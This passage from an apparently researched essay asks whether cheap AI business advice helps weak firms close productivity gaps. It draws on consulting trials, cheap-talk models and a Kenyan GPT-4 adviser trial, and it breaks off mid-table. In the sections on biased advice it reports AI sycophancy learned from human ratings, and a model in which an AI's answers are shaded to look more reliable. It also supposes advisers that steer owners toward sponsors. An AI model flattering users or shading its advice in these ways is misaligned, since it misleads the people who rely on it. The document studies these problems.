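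The basic theory is a short calculation. Suppose an owner promises a yearly bonus to workers who report faults. Call the firm's profit C in a year when the workers cooperate and the owner pays, D when they cooperate and he keeps the money, and P in every year after that, when they no longer bother. If r is the rate at which he discounts next year's profit, keeping the promise pays as long as

r < (C − P) / (D − C)

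With profits of 100, 130 and 90, the limit is 10/30, or about 0.33. The rate r includes the firm's chance of closing. Ignoring ordinary interest, a firm with a 90% chance of surviving each year has an r of 0.11, so its owner does better to pay. If the chance of survival is 70%, r is 0.43 and the owner does better to keep the money. Workers can also guess whether the owner will pay. If this is right, a struggling firm will have the most trouble getting the cooperation it most needs, however good the advice it receives.

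The calculation also assumes that everyone knows what counts as keeping the promise. Gibbons and Henderson think reaching this understanding is at least as difficult as making the promise believable. An owner might become believable overnight, for example by paying a large bonus, but a shared understanding of who owes what takes time to build. Each problem also makes the other worse, because when a manager does something unexpected, the workers have to decide whether they misunderstood the deal or he is cheating. A language model can summarise the more than 300 books about Toyota in seconds, but a summary does not create that shared understanding.

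The evidence here is thinner than for the other obstacles, and much of it is case histories of famous companies. *The Real Effects of Relational Contracts* used field experiments with drivers at a large US logistics company that was arguably moving from one informal understanding to another while its formal rules and pay stayed the same. Productivity was an eighth of one percent higher at the sites under the new understanding, a very small difference compared with the gaps between firms. Not every good practice needs years of trust, either. The treated mills in Mumbai adopted new ways of recording, storing and maintaining things within two years.

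### Which firms would gain from AI

If these obstacles are the main ones, AI advice should help the best-run firms most. A well-run firm already tracks its defects, so its managers can spot problems and give the AI advisor figures to work with, and its staff will probably try what the managers pass on. A badly run firm has no such figures, its owner thinks all is well, and its staff may not carry out a good suggestion.

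Computers are a precedent for AI advisors. Their effect on productivity has varied widely between firms, and Bloom and colleagues report that it seems to be much larger in firms that delegate decisions and that hire, promote and pay according to ability and effort. In the World Management Survey, productivity may also rise faster with management scores at the top of the range, above about 4.2. That would make sense if each good practice makes the others more valuable, because a piece of advice would then help a firm more if it had already taken the rest.

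On this view, cheap AI advice would widen the productivity gap that its supporters hope it will close. In Syverson's typical American industry, the productivity ratio between strong and weak plants is 1.92. If AI advice raised the strong plant's productivity by 10% and the weak plant's by 2%, the ratio would rise to 2.07, although both plants would be better off.

The prediction depends heavily on the adviser waiting for a question. Good consultants usually begin with a diagnosis, because they know that clients misjudge their own firms. An AI adviser could begin the same way. It could ask an owner the World Management Survey's open questions, request last month's record of rejected goods, ask how the cutters are paid, and then show the owner how the firm compares with others of its size. The Indonesian table is good evidence for this reply, since it changed what farmers did by showing them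 something they had never thought to ask about. Such an adviser would sometimes have to contradict an owner who rates the firm 8 out of 10, which a flattering one would not do.

However, diagnosis has had mixed results so far, in other settings as well as in the control plants in Mumbai. Scur and colleagues rate the evidence on giving managers information and comparisons with other firms as weak, mainly because there is little of it. Their examples include two school programmes. A large one in India that combined information with targeted support had no effect on management or on pupils' results, while a similar one in Mexico raised test scores.

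A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning firms to no adviser, an adviser that only answers questions, or the same adviser told to diagnose the firm first. The researchers would need to score management practices themselves, before and after, because managers' own ratings are too unreliable to use. They would also need enough weak firms, identified in advance, to compare with the strong ones. Ideally, they would also ask every manager for a self-rating at the start and end. If the diagnosing adviser brought weak firms' self-ratings into line with their measured scores and their practices then improved, ignorance was the obstacle and a cheap adviser can remove it. If owners came to see that their firms were badly run and still changed nothing, the obstacle is control, pay or trust, and better questions from the adviser will not remove it.

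## The view that advice serves whoever controls the adviser

The two views so far disagree about what a weak firm would do with good advice, but both assume the adviser will give it. Critics of the consulting industry doubt this, because they expect advice to suit the people who choose the adviser, pay it and judge its work. If they are right, a firm can follow expert advice fully and be no more productive, because the advice was not meant to raise productivity.

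The worry is bigger for AI because one supplier advises so many firms. A consultant who favours one software company can mislead only a few clients a year. If a slight bias in ChatGPT's answers led each of the 2.8 million American business owners in OpenAI's estimate to spend an extra $50 a year on one company's products, few owners would notice, but that company's sales would rise by $140 million a year.

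### What critics say about consultants

*What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) sorts the research on consulting into three accounts. In the first, consultants bring knowledge, as they did in Mumbai. In the second, which the paper traces to the management scholar Jeffrey Pfeffer and the historian Christopher McKenna, consultants lend authority to decisions that managers have already made. In the third, which it traces to McKenna and the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington, consultants help one group in a firm take income from another.

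Hiring consultants might lend authority to what a director already wants to do. If he proposes closing a plant himself, the union will say he is protecting his bonus, but if a famous consultancy recommends the closure after two months of study, his opponents have to argue with experts. One consultant told Bijnens and his co-authors that firms use consultants to reach agreement faster and to sell their conclusions "more convincingly to stakeholders". This can be useful when the closure is necessary, but it helps a director push through a bad decision just as well.

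The researchers asked 70 academics and 37 current or former consultants which accounts they agreed with:

| What consultants do | Academics who agree | Consultants who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Improve productivity and help firms grow | 51% | 79% |
| Lend legitimacy to tough decisions that managers already want to make | 64% | 52% |
| Cut costs and move income from workers to managers and shareholders | 45% | 10% |

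These are opinions from a small sample, and the paper's data on Belgian firms give little support to the claim about workers' income. But consultants have no obvious reason to exaggerate how often they simply approve their clients' plans, so the 52% deserves some weight.

AI may lend a decision less authority than a consultancy would, because the director's opponents can use it too. A union representative can ask the same chatbot for the case against closing the plant and will probably get a decent one. On the other hand, the director can reword his question ten times in private and show the board only the answer he likes, whereas consultants would charge him for each new opinion.

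### Three distortions

The critics' complaint covers several problems that need different remedies. Suppose the owner of a furniture workshop with 20 employees asks an AI adviser why profits are falling, and says that the staff have become lazy. The actual cause is that the workshop's prices are too low.

| What bends the advice | What the adviser tells the owner | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the person who asks | The staff do seem to be the problem | The owner, and probably the staff |
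| Favouring whoever pays the adviser | Buy a sponsor's stock-control software | The owner |
| Serving the owner at other people's expense | Raise prices, and cut overtime pay too, since few of the staff could find better jobs | The staff |

The last answer may be entirely correct. The other two are bad advice, and economists have worked out in some detail how each comes about.

### Advice from someone with another interest

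*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) lists management consulting, lobbying and financial advice as fields where the expert and the decision maker often want different things. The standard analysis of such advice comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982).

In the simplest version of their model, the best decision for the owner is a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the adviser knows t, and the owner chooses y after hearing the advice. The owner's loss is (y − t)², so big mistakes hurt much more than small ones. The adviser's loss is (y − t − b)², so the adviser always wants a decision higher than the owner's best one by b, the bias. The advice affects these losses only through the owner's decision, and the owner cannot check it.

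Suppose the workshop's owner is deciding how much to spend on software this year, from nothing to $100,000. The adviser earns a commission and wants him to spend $5,000 more than is best, so b is 1/20. If the owner believed any figure he heard, the adviser would say $45,000 whenever the right figure was $40,000. Knowing this, the owner would subtract $5,000. The adviser would then say $50,000, and so on, so the owner can't believe any exact figure.

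Vague advice can still be believable. Suppose the adviser says only "a little", "a fair amount" or "a lot". Exaggerating now means moving up a whole category, which may lead the owner to spend more than even the adviser wants. For this to work, an adviser whose information falls exactly on the border between two categories must not care which one he names. His preferred spending, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the amounts the owner would spend on hearing each. A little algebra shows that each category has to be wider than the one below it by 4b. If there are N categories and the lowest has width d, the widths add up to

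Nd + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since d has to be positive, N different messages are believable only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. When b is 1/20, this expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so at most three are believable. The borders between the three categories are at about $13,300 and $46,700, and the owner spends the midpoint of whichever category he hears, which is $6,700, $30,000 or $73,300. When b is 1/4, the expression is already 1 for two messages, so the owner learns nothing and spends $50,000 whatever the adviser says.

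The same formula gives the owner's typical error (the square root of his average loss) for other biases:

| Extra spending the adviser wants | Messages the owner can believe | Owner's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 7 | $5,700 |
| $5,000 | 3 | $12,600 |
| $10,000 | 2 | $17,600 |
| $25,000 or more | 1 (no information) | $28,900 |

In the first three rows, the error is larger than the bias that caused it. In the second row, an owner who spent whatever the adviser wanted would be off by only $5,000, but he can't commit to doing so, because once he hears a figure he will want to reduce it. The adviser gains nothing from the bias either, because the owner allows for it and spends $50,000 on average, the same as with honest advice. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides (Wolitzky, 2024), points out that both sides in this version would prefer more informative advice.

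Disclosing a commission therefore lets the owner protect himself from overspending, but it doesn't give him the detail an unbiased adviser would have provided.

All this assumes that the owner knows the size of the bias, as MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture on the model explains. An owner who wrongly believes there is no bias overspends by $5,000 every time. Users of AI rarely know how large the bias is. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) notes that they can't see an AI system's training data or test results and can't independently verify that it works in their interests. The bias might come from the AI model's developer, from advertising, or from the operator, the company that builds a product on the model and writes its standing instructions.

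Even an adviser who wants almost the same thing as the owner can mislead him. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser who agrees with the decision maker about which projects are better but ignores the value of rejecting them all. To avoid a rejection, the adviser favours projects that look good at first glance, sometimes over one that would be better for both sides. An AI adviser that gets credit when owners follow its suggestions might recommend a new logo over a stockroom inventory for the same reason.

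### Advice judged by the person who asked

Advice can go wrong even when nobody bribes the adviser. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) looks at firms where a boss needs a worker to find something out but can judge his report only against her own opinion. Paying him more when the two are close makes some sense. If both people have investigated, both should be near the truth and therefore near each other, while a worker who didn't investigate would often be far off.

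A worker who has some idea of what the boss thinks has a reason to move his report towards her opinion. Suppose she believes that 4% of the workshop's chairs are faulty, and he inspects them and finds 10%. His bonus is $500, minus $10 times the square of the gap between his report and her opinion. Reporting 10% earns him $140, 7% earns $410 and 4% earns the full $500. If he knows her opinion exactly, he can earn the full bonus without inspecting any chairs. If he has only a hint of it, he will report a figure between what he found and what he thinks she believes, and she can't correct for this because she doesn't know what hint he had. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025), a paper on information in organisations, adds that a subordinate who contradicts the boss also risks looking incompetent or having to defend his reasoning.

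Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honest reports. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows instead that a well-designed contract can, in theory, get both effort and honest reports.

AI companies face a version of this problem when they train models on people's ratings of answers. A rater who doesn't know the right answer, like the boss, has only an opinion to judge by. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined existing ratings and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. People sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one, and so did preference models, which learn to predict human ratings and then guide training. The result is sycophancy,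 a tendency to agree with or praise the user beyond what the facts support.

The AI adviser has an easier job than Prendergast's worker because it doesn't have to guess the workshop owner's opinion of the staff, which he included in his question. The equivalent of dropping incentive pay would be to train the AI only on tasks with checkable answers, rather than on people's approval. That works for arithmetic and computer code. But whether a workshop should have raised its prices may not be clear for a year, if ever, so training for business advice will probably keep relying on opinion.

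### Advice that is accurate and loyal

Neither theory covers the case in which the owner gets the advice he wants and the advice is correct. Suppose the workshop adds $1 million of value a year and pays $600,000 in wages. The adviser correctly works out that the owner can cut overtime rates without losing staff. Wages fall to $550,000, while the same people work the same hours and make the same number of chairs. Profit rises by $50,000, and the labour share, the part of value added that goes to workers, falls from 60% to 55%.

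Output per hour hasn't changed, so the workshop is no closer to its stronger rivals. But an economist who measured labour by the wage bill would record a 9% rise in productivity. The adviser would pass tests of both accuracy and loyalty.

Lange argues that AI developers owe their users the duties of a fiduciary, someone who has discretion over another person's interests and has undertaken to act for that person. These duties are loyalty, care, good faith and candour. They would rule out flattering a firm's owner to keep his subscription or steering him to a sponsor. They would not protect his staff, because developers owe these duties to the user. Lange also observes that an employer is not a fiduciary for employees, despite having a great deal of control over them, so neither the developer nor the employer owes the staff loyalty.

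This may not be a distortion. People don't usually call a lawyer biased for helping an employer negotiate, and most would leave the protection of workers to labour law and unions. Staff can also ask an AI adviser about their pay, for the same low price. But the adviser will usually be more useful to the owner, who can give it the payroll, the order book and the accounts, while the staff have only their payslips.

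Higher productivity can also hurt workers. The treated mills in Mumbai saved money partly by paying fewer people to mend faulty cloth. This made the mills more efficient, but some of the menders may have lost their jobs.

### What reputation and competition can do

The usual reply is that bad advisers lose customers. Block (2001), in a comment on Prendergast's article, argues that firms relying on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the problem mainly affects governments. In the Crawford–Sobel model, suppliers also have a reason to be honest, because a known bias earns them nothing. A supplier that could prove it took no commissions would have a more useful product to sell. Owners can also compare advisers, which is much cheaper with a second chatbot than with a second consultancy. Wolitzky's slides show that two advisers with different biases can both tell the truth if the owner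 responds to any disagreement with a decision that neither of them wants. In practice that decision would often hurt the owner too, so the threat may not be believable.

Some evidence suggests that the market restrains flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make economic decisions, some of them after talking to a chatbot. When the researchers told the chatbot to flatter more, people found it less useful and less enjoyable and were somewhat less willing to use it again, though the last result is statistically weak. They also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more flattery. They suggest that users generally take the flattery they expect into account.

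However, Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that existing models may already flatter about as much as users like. Competition would then keep flattery at that level instead of removing it.

Reputation works badly when customers can't tell good advice from bad. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, cite a result by Gentzkow and Shapiro that people rate a source more highly when it agrees with what they already believe. This can happen even if they reason correctly. Suppose an owner is 80% sure that his firm is well run, and thinks his adviser is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or mediocre (right 60% of the time). If the adviser says the firm is well run, the owner should raise his estimate of the chance that the adviser is excellent from 50% to 59%. If the adviser says the firm is badly run, he should lower it to 31%. Most managers overrate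 their own firms, so an honest adviser would lose standing with the owners who most need its advice. Good records could later show that the adviser was right, but badly run firms tend not to have them.

Cheng and Reshidi show that wanting to look reliable can itself distort an AI's answers. In their model, an AI company wants each user to think its AI is as reliable on their topic as on the topics it advertises. Suppose an owner believes that 5% of his chairs are faulty, and the evidence points to 15%. A very reliable AI would answer perhaps 14%, close to the evidence. A less reliable one should answer 10%, because its evidence gives less reason to move away from the owner's estimate. If the owner checks all answers equally often, the company does best when the weaker AI exaggerates, perhaps to 12%, so that it looks more like the reliable one. If he checks surprising answers much more often,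 the company may do best with 8%, which he is less likely to check. In the model, complete honesty is never the company's best policy, whichever answers the owner tends to check.

This is a mathematical argument, and it doesn't show that any company trains its AI this way. But the behaviour it assumes in users is realistic. Cheng and Reshidi note that checking only the surprises makes sense for people who are blamed for an error only if they changed something. Many hired plant managers are in that position.

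Competition among suppliers does not help the workshop's staff, because they are not the customers. If one supplier's adviser refused to help cut overtime pay, the owner could switch to one that would. As suppliers compete harder to be loyal to owners, each risks losing more business by refusing.

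## How much hands-on help firms need before advice works

Advice should be enough for weak firms if all they lack is knowledge. But if they lack the means to act on it, advice alone should change little, and firms should gain more when the helper does more of the work. Trials of human help allow a rough comparison because the helpers did very different amounts. A teacher explains bookkeeping to a class and leaves the rest to the owners. A consultant may work with one owner to set up the accounts. An outside bookkeeper does the accounts, so the owner doesn't need to learn anything.

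The Mumbai mills changed much more with hands-on help than with recommendations alone, but there were only 17 firms, all of them large.

### Courses, rules of thumb and advice from a distance

Business courses for small firms long had a poor reputation. *Consulting and Capital Experiments with Microenterprise Tailors in Ghana* (Karlan, Knight and Udry, 2014) compares its results with ten earlier estimates of how training affected profits or revenue. The ten estimates average a gain of 10.5%, though only two are statistically significant. Small shops' profits vary so much that a trial with a few hundred of them will usually fail to detect an effect of this size. We should therefore expect a run of disappointing trials even if training works.

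David McKenzie, a World Bank economist who also worked on the Mumbai experiment, pooled the training trials to reassess the claim that training doesn't work. *Upgrading Businesses for More and Modern Jobs* (Grover 2025) gives pooled figures from McKenzie's work and a later review. Traditional courses raise sales by about 6% and profits by about 12%. Alternatives, such as lessons in personal initiative or support from a mentor, raise sales by 11% and profits by 15%.

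These gains are worthwhile for a cheap course, but they are small compared with the productivity gaps. If a course let the weak plants in Syverson's typical industry sell 6% more from the same inputs, while the strong plants gained nothing, the productivity ratio between them would fall from 1.92 to 1.81.

Shorter advice can work about as well. Some programmes teach only rules of thumb, such as buying a second wallet for the business's money. Grover reports that such rules raised sales and profits by 5–9% in the Dominican Republic and 7–8% in Ecuador. Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018), in *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises*, add that in one trial the rules had large effects for owners with little schooling and poor practices, but not for more advanced businesses. To narrow a gap between firms, a policy has to help the weaker ones more, as the rules did in that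 trial.

Short rules fit in a text message, and some programmes send advice on saving and stock that way. Longer advice can also work remotely. In Jordan, 30 short videos on digital marketing, with online consulting over three months, raised the weekly revenue of women's businesses by 18%. In Guatemala, a self-paced course for nearly 500 franchise store owners raised sales by 6–13% and profits by 16–22%, though these owners also had the support of a multinational company.

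An Indonesian programme, however, suggests that some firms can act on advice with little hands-on help. It gave small retailers a handbook of good local practices and a little consulting, for about $100 per firm. According to Grover, sales rose by 17% and profits by 35%. Because the practices came from similar shops, the retailers may not have shared the doubts that kept many Mumbai owners from trying American or Japanese methods.

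### Coaches who teach and show

The Ghanaian trial gave much more personal help to much smaller firms. Its 160 tailors in Accra had at most five employees and apprentices, and about a third had none. Consultants from Ernst & Young coached 77 of them in their own shops for a year, in visits of 30 to 60 minutes. Roughly half of the 77 also received a cash grant of about $133. The researchers had planned 3,000 hours of consulting, but scheduling problems cut this to about 1,200, and the average tailor spent ten hours with a consultant. At Ernst & Young's normal rate of $75 an hour, that would cost $750, nearly eight months of a typical tailor's profit.

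The tailors did change how they worked. Before the trial, 17% of them kept written records. After six months of coaching, 63% of the coached tailors did, but a year after the visits ended the share had fallen to 28%. Their broader score for business practices at first rose about six percentage points from around 40%, then fell back to the control group's level.

Neither coaching alone nor cash alone raised the tailors' profits. Over the whole period, tailors who received only coaching earned just 0.9 cedis a month more than the control group's 146, and after six months they were earning 26 cedis less. Karlan and colleagues think the tailors tried the new practices, found that they didn't raise profits and sensibly gave them up. Tailors who received only the grant ended up with lower profits than the control group.

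Neither of the first two views predicts this. The tailors learned the practices and carried them out, but they seem to have been worth little in a one-person workshop. This supports the suspicion that as firms get smaller, the benefits of formal management shrink even faster.

However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest gain. The 95% confidence interval extends to a gain of 28% of profits, well above the average gain from training of about 10%. Because profits vary so much, a trial would need about 17 times as many tailors to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% gain.

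There were also large differences between tailors behind the average. The researchers describe two, Sarah and Jess, who both received coaching and cash. Sarah already kept records and had good machines. She began sewing clothes to sell from the shop and hired a second employee. Her monthly profit rose from 90 cedis to 333. Jess was caring for her sick mother and never managed to save for a padlock for her kiosk. Her profit rose from 30 cedis to 80, an increase less than half the control group's average. Two selected cases are weak evidence, but if coaching worked only for people like Sarah, it would widen the gap between tailors.

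The United States offers this kind of help permanently through its publicly funded Small Business Development Centers, which advise over a million clients a year and follow the principle that "we teach and show, but we do not do". *The Impact of Publicly Funded Small Business Advisory Services* (Kaplan and Raimondi, 2026) covers the Northern California network from 2006 to 2023. The median client had 1.5 employees and $18,200 in annual revenue, and received two hours of advice a year.

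More motivated owners probably seek more advice, so simply comparing heavy and light users would mislead. Kaplan and Raimondi instead studied what happened when centres opened, closed or moved, which changed how far clients were from their advisers. When a centre was 20 miles closer, a client took 0.15 more hours of advice a year, an increase of 7.5%. More meetings take place in person in rural areas, and the effect there was more than twice as large as in cities.

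They estimate that each extra hour of advice raised annual revenue by 3.6–5.2% and employment by 1.6–2.9%. For the median client, that is $655–$946 in revenue, while an hour of an adviser's time costs $230.60. These effects look too large. At the lower figure, ten extra hours would raise revenue by over 40%, but ten hours had no measurable effect on the Ghanaian tailors. The study is not a randomized trial, and centres may open where business is already picking up. The network also recorded revenue so rarely that the researchers had to average it by industry, county and year. In an earlier randomized trial in the US, which Kaplan and Raimondi discuss, free entrepreneurship training produced little lasting gain in performance.

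The figures on use are more reliable than those on revenue. Half of these owners took two hours of help a year or less, even though they had already signed up for a publicly funded program, which suggests that a low price may not be enough to get firms to use advice.

### Consultants who help make the changes

In Puebla, Mexico, consultants were to diagnose what kept a firm from growing, suggest solutions and help put them into practice. Bruhn and colleagues randomly chose 150 of 432 interested firms and offered them four hours a week with a local consultant for a year. The firms had 14 employees on average. A year's consulting cost $11,856, of which the state paid 70–90%.

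A year later, total factor productivity was about 28% higher in the firms offered consulting than in the control group, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to 65%. Only two of the 11 practices in the survey clearly changed. The share of firms that had made a new marketing effort was 13 percentage points higher, and the share that kept formal accounts was 8 points higher. The researchers think changes in the other practices didn't show up because each consultant worked on whatever that firm needed.

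The most quoted result, that employment rose by 57% over the following five years, deserves caution. Mexico's social security institute would not release figures for individual firms, so the estimate is based only on the average employment of each group in each of seven years, 14 numbers in all. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in any single year. In 2013 the treated firms averaged 17 employees with a standard deviation of 90, which suggests that a very few firms grew enormously while most stayed small.

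Only 80 of the 150 firms took up the offer. Before the programme, those 80 had about 2.4 times the sales of firms that declined, after accounting for staff and assets. So the help went mainly to the stronger firms, even though the state paid most of the bill. Most of the firms that declined said they could no longer afford their share, which is good evidence that price keeps some weak firms from getting advice. In Mumbai, by contrast, the help was free and owners turned it down for other reasons.

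Colombia's government tested two ways of delivering consulting to car parts makers. Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie (2020), in *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting*, randomly divided 159 firms, with 59 employees on average, into three equal sets. All of them received a two-week diagnosis. One set then got 500 hours of individual consulting per firm, at $28,950. Another got 408 hours in groups of three to eight firms, mostly in meeting rooms away from the factory, at $10,500. The third set, the control, got nothing more.

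Individual and group consulting both raised the share of good practices that firms used by 8–10 percentage points, from 56% in the control group. Over the next three to four years, group consulting raised sales by 28–33% and employment by 6–15 workers. The estimates for individual consulting were 5–13% and 2–7 workers, and the sales gain was not statistically significant.

Individual consulting did not outperform group consulting, even though it gave firms more personal attention. One explanation is that it was less hands-on than its price suggests. The individual consultants mostly taught managers to measure performance, did little of the implementation and seldom made specific recommendations, such as exporting a certain product to Ecuador. Group consulting also put managers in contact with other firms that had the same problems. Managers tended to improve the practices that the rest of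 their group was also working on, whether or not any member was already good at them. A year later, 54% of the group firms were still in touch with other members.

The advantage of group consulting lasted. *Group Consulting Continues to Benefit Firms after a Decade* (Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney, 2026) tracked the firms in official records up to 2024. By 2021–22, sales in the group firms were 55% higher than they would otherwise have been, and profits were 48% higher, or $475,000 a year. These figures count closed firms as having no sales. Among surviving firms, the sales gain was about 28% and not statistically significant. The estimates for individual consulting were roughly half as large and could be due to chance. In government surveys from 2018 and 2020, the share of good management practices in use was 6 percentage points higher in the group firms than in the control firms, and less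 than one point higher in the individually advised firms.

Group consulting may also have helped the weakest firms most. Among the quarter of firms with the worst management at the start, 92% of those offered group consulting were still operating in 2024, compared with 56% in the control group. Each percentage is based on only about 13 firms, and the statistical support for the pattern is weak. Still, it is one of the few signs in these trials that help can narrow a gap between firms.

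Intensive help can also fail. Another Colombian programme offered consulting to raise productivity and exports. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Maximising management consulting*, it aimed to reach 200 firms in 13 sectors. Iacovone and his co-authors report that its effects were zero or negative.

### Someone else does the work

A Nigerian trial compares the different kinds of help most directly. Stephen Anderson and David McKenzie (2022) randomly assigned small firms to classroom training, consulting, help hiring a marketing or finance specialist, or help paying an outside provider to do such work. Hiring and outsourcing both did better than training.

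Grover reports that outsourcing raised employment by 25% after two years, while consulting inside the firm raised it by 21%. Their effects on profit were also similar, but outsourcing cost half as much. The programme cost about $2,000 per firm and added $98 a month to profits, so it would pay for itself in about 20 months.

Firms did just as well when an outside provider handled their marketing or accounts as when consultants tried to make the owner better at these tasks. This is some evidence against the view that ignorance is the main problem. It also suggests that an owner needn't master every skill the firm uses, which large companies have always taken for granted.

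### Comparing the trials

| Programme | What the helper did | Cost per firm | Change in practices | Effect on the business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional courses, pooled | Taught a class | Varies | Varies | Sales +6%, profits +12% |
| Ghana, tailors | Coached, 10 hours | About $750 | +6 points, then none | No gain in profit |
| US advisory centres | Taught and showed, typically 2 hours a year | $231 an hour | Not measured | Revenue +3.6–5.2% per extra hour |
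| Colombia, individual | Taught and advised, 500 hours | $28,950 | +8–10 points | Sales +5–13% (uncertain) |
| Colombia, groups | Taught and advised, 408 hours | $10,500 | +8–10 points | Sales +28–33%, profits +5–26% |
| Mexico | Diagnosed and helped make changes, about 200 hours | $11,856 | 2 of 11 practices improved | TFP +28%, jobs +57% after five years |
| Nigeria, consulting | Advised inside the firm | About $4,000 | Not given | Jobs +21% |
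| Nigeria, outsourcing | Did the task | About $2,000 | Not given | Jobs +25%, profits +$98 a month |

The table can't separate the effect of hands-on help from the effects of firm size and spending. From top to bottom, firms seem to gain more as the helper does more, but the firms also get bigger. The tailors worked alone or with a few apprentices, while the Mexican firms had 14 employees and the Colombian firms had 59. A firm with 59 employees has more to gain from a budget or a set of performance indicators, and it has managers with time to work on them. The costs also differ almost forty-fold.

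Comparing types of help within a single trial avoids this problem, but only three trials do so. In Mumbai, help with implementation worked better than a diagnosis alone. In Nigeria, doing the work for firms worked better than teaching them to do it, and matched consulting at half the cost. In Colombia, firms that received less individual attention did at least as well as those that received more. Together, these trials suggest that explaining things to an owner is the weakest form of help, but not that results improve steadily with more consultant time in the firm.

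The measurements are poor too. In the Mexican control group, the standard deviation of monthly profit was more than eight times the average, so a few unusual firms can create or hide an effect. In many of these surveys, owners report their own figures, and those who got free help may overstate their results to please the researchers. Official records avoid this bias but often leave out the smallest firms. Colombia's manufacturing survey, for example, covered only 120 of the 159 firms.

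Nearly all the firms in these trials had also asked for help, or at least agreed to it. The Ghanaian trial is an exception, because the researchers picked tailors from a list of all those in eight neighbourhoods and none refused. That trial also showed the least benefit from advice. If the other trials had chosen firms this way, their average effects might well have been smaller.

### The prediction for AI

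Like a teacher or coach, an AI adviser that answers questions in text explains what to do and leaves the owner to do it. If the comparison holds, the adviser should raise sales by around 6% and profits by around 12%, with some of the new habits fading within a year or two. A trial with a few hundred small firms would then probably find no significant average effect, even if the adviser worked as well as a good course. This affects how to interpret the Kenyan trial of an AI adviser.

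An AI adviser might help firms more than courses or consultants do, or it might help less. Courses end, and the visits in Accra stopped after a year, but an owner who forgets how to price an order can still ask an AI adviser. It can also fit its answers to one business, which a classroom teacher can't. But the consultants in Accra went to the shop and noticed when a tailor was rude to a customer. With an adviser on a phone, the owner usually has to start the conversation, and the Californian figures suggest that many owners will do so only a couple of times a year.

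An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks itself, is closer to the Nigerian outsourcing. An agent should raise profits without teaching the owner anything, and the gains should last only as long as the firm keeps using it. It could also make some practices worthwhile that weren't before. Suppose written records bring a tailor an extra 10 cedis a month but take time worth 15 cedis. She is right to drop them, as many tailors in Accra did. If an agent compiles the records from photos of her receipts and she spends only 2 cedis' worth of time on them, she gains 8 cedis a month.

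The comparison with outsourcing is limited, however, because the Nigerian firms outsourced marketing and accounts, which an outsider can do from an office. Holding a weaving mill's morning quality meeting or oiling its looms takes someone at the mill. The World Management Survey also leaves marketing and finance out of its scores. An agent that did them well might raise a weak firm's profits a good deal without changing how its shop floor runs.

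## Whether weak firms gain from AI advice

Researchers gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser in 2023 and could not distinguish its average effect from zero, which is common in trials with a few hundred small firms. But owners whose firms were already doing well may have gained over 15%, while those whose firms were doing badly did nearly 10% worse than they would have without the adviser.

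*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, *Management Science*, 2026) provides the most direct evidence so far on whether cheap AI advice helps weak firms catch up.

### The trial

The researchers recruited business owners through Facebook advertisements for a short paid survey, which did not mention AI. After three rounds of questions, they had 640 owners and gave the AI assistant to 322 of them, chosen at random. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. About two-thirds were men. Most sold food or clothes, farmed, or offered computer services, and their profits averaged about 19,550 shillings (roughly $120) a month.

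The assistant ran on GPT-4, released that March, and owners used it through WhatsApp. The researchers spent several months writing its instructions and asked Kenyan business owners to comment on its answers. They instructed GPT-4 to learn about the business, suggest three to five practical strategies and avoid costly or high-tech ones. Each reply ended with an invitation to type a number for more detail on one of the suggestions. The researchers warned owners that some of the advice might be wrong and encouraged them to describe their business in detail. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that the assistant cost only a few dollars per person once it was built.

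The 318 owners in the control group got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Earlier research had found that sending people such guides does not improve their results, so the guides served as a placebo. Because both groups received something, the AI group was less likely to report better figures just to please the researchers.

In four follow-up surveys, most of them answered between early September and late October 2023, owners reported their revenue and profit for the past 7 and 30 days. The researchers capped extreme values, put the four figures on a common scale and averaged them into one index. They classed owners whose index was below the median before the trial as "low performers" and the rest as "high performers".

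The published abstract gives the effects as percentages. Otis and colleagues had given confidence intervals in a draft from February 2024, in standard deviations (s.d.) of the index:

| Effect of the AI assistant | Published estimate | 2024 draft, with 95% interval | Published p-value, corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | Not detectable | +0.05 s.d. (−0.06 to 0.16) | 0.32 |
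| Low performers | Nearly −10% | −0.09 s.d. (−0.15 to −0.03) | 0.02 |
| High performers | Over +15% | +0.19 s.d. (−0.02 to 0.38) | 0.09 |
| Difference between the two | Over 0.20 s.d. | 0.27 s.d. (0.06 to 0.48) | 0.02 |

The draft's intervals run from a loss of roughly 15% to a loss of 3% for low performers, and from a loss of 2% to a gain of 30% for high performers. So the evidence that the assistant hurt weaker firms is stronger than the evidence that it helped stronger ones. The average effect is less informative, because its interval allows for anything from no benefit to a gain about as large as that from a good training course.

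"Worse" here means worse than similar owners in the control group. Average monthly profits rose by about a third over the trial, so a low performer who had the assistant may still have earned more than before it began.

### What this does to the gap

Suppose a strong firm earns 200 shillings a day and a weak one earns 100.

| What the adviser does | Weak firm | Strong firm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
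| Nothing | 100 | 200 | 2.00 |
| Raises both firms' earnings by 10% | 110 | 220 | 2.00 |
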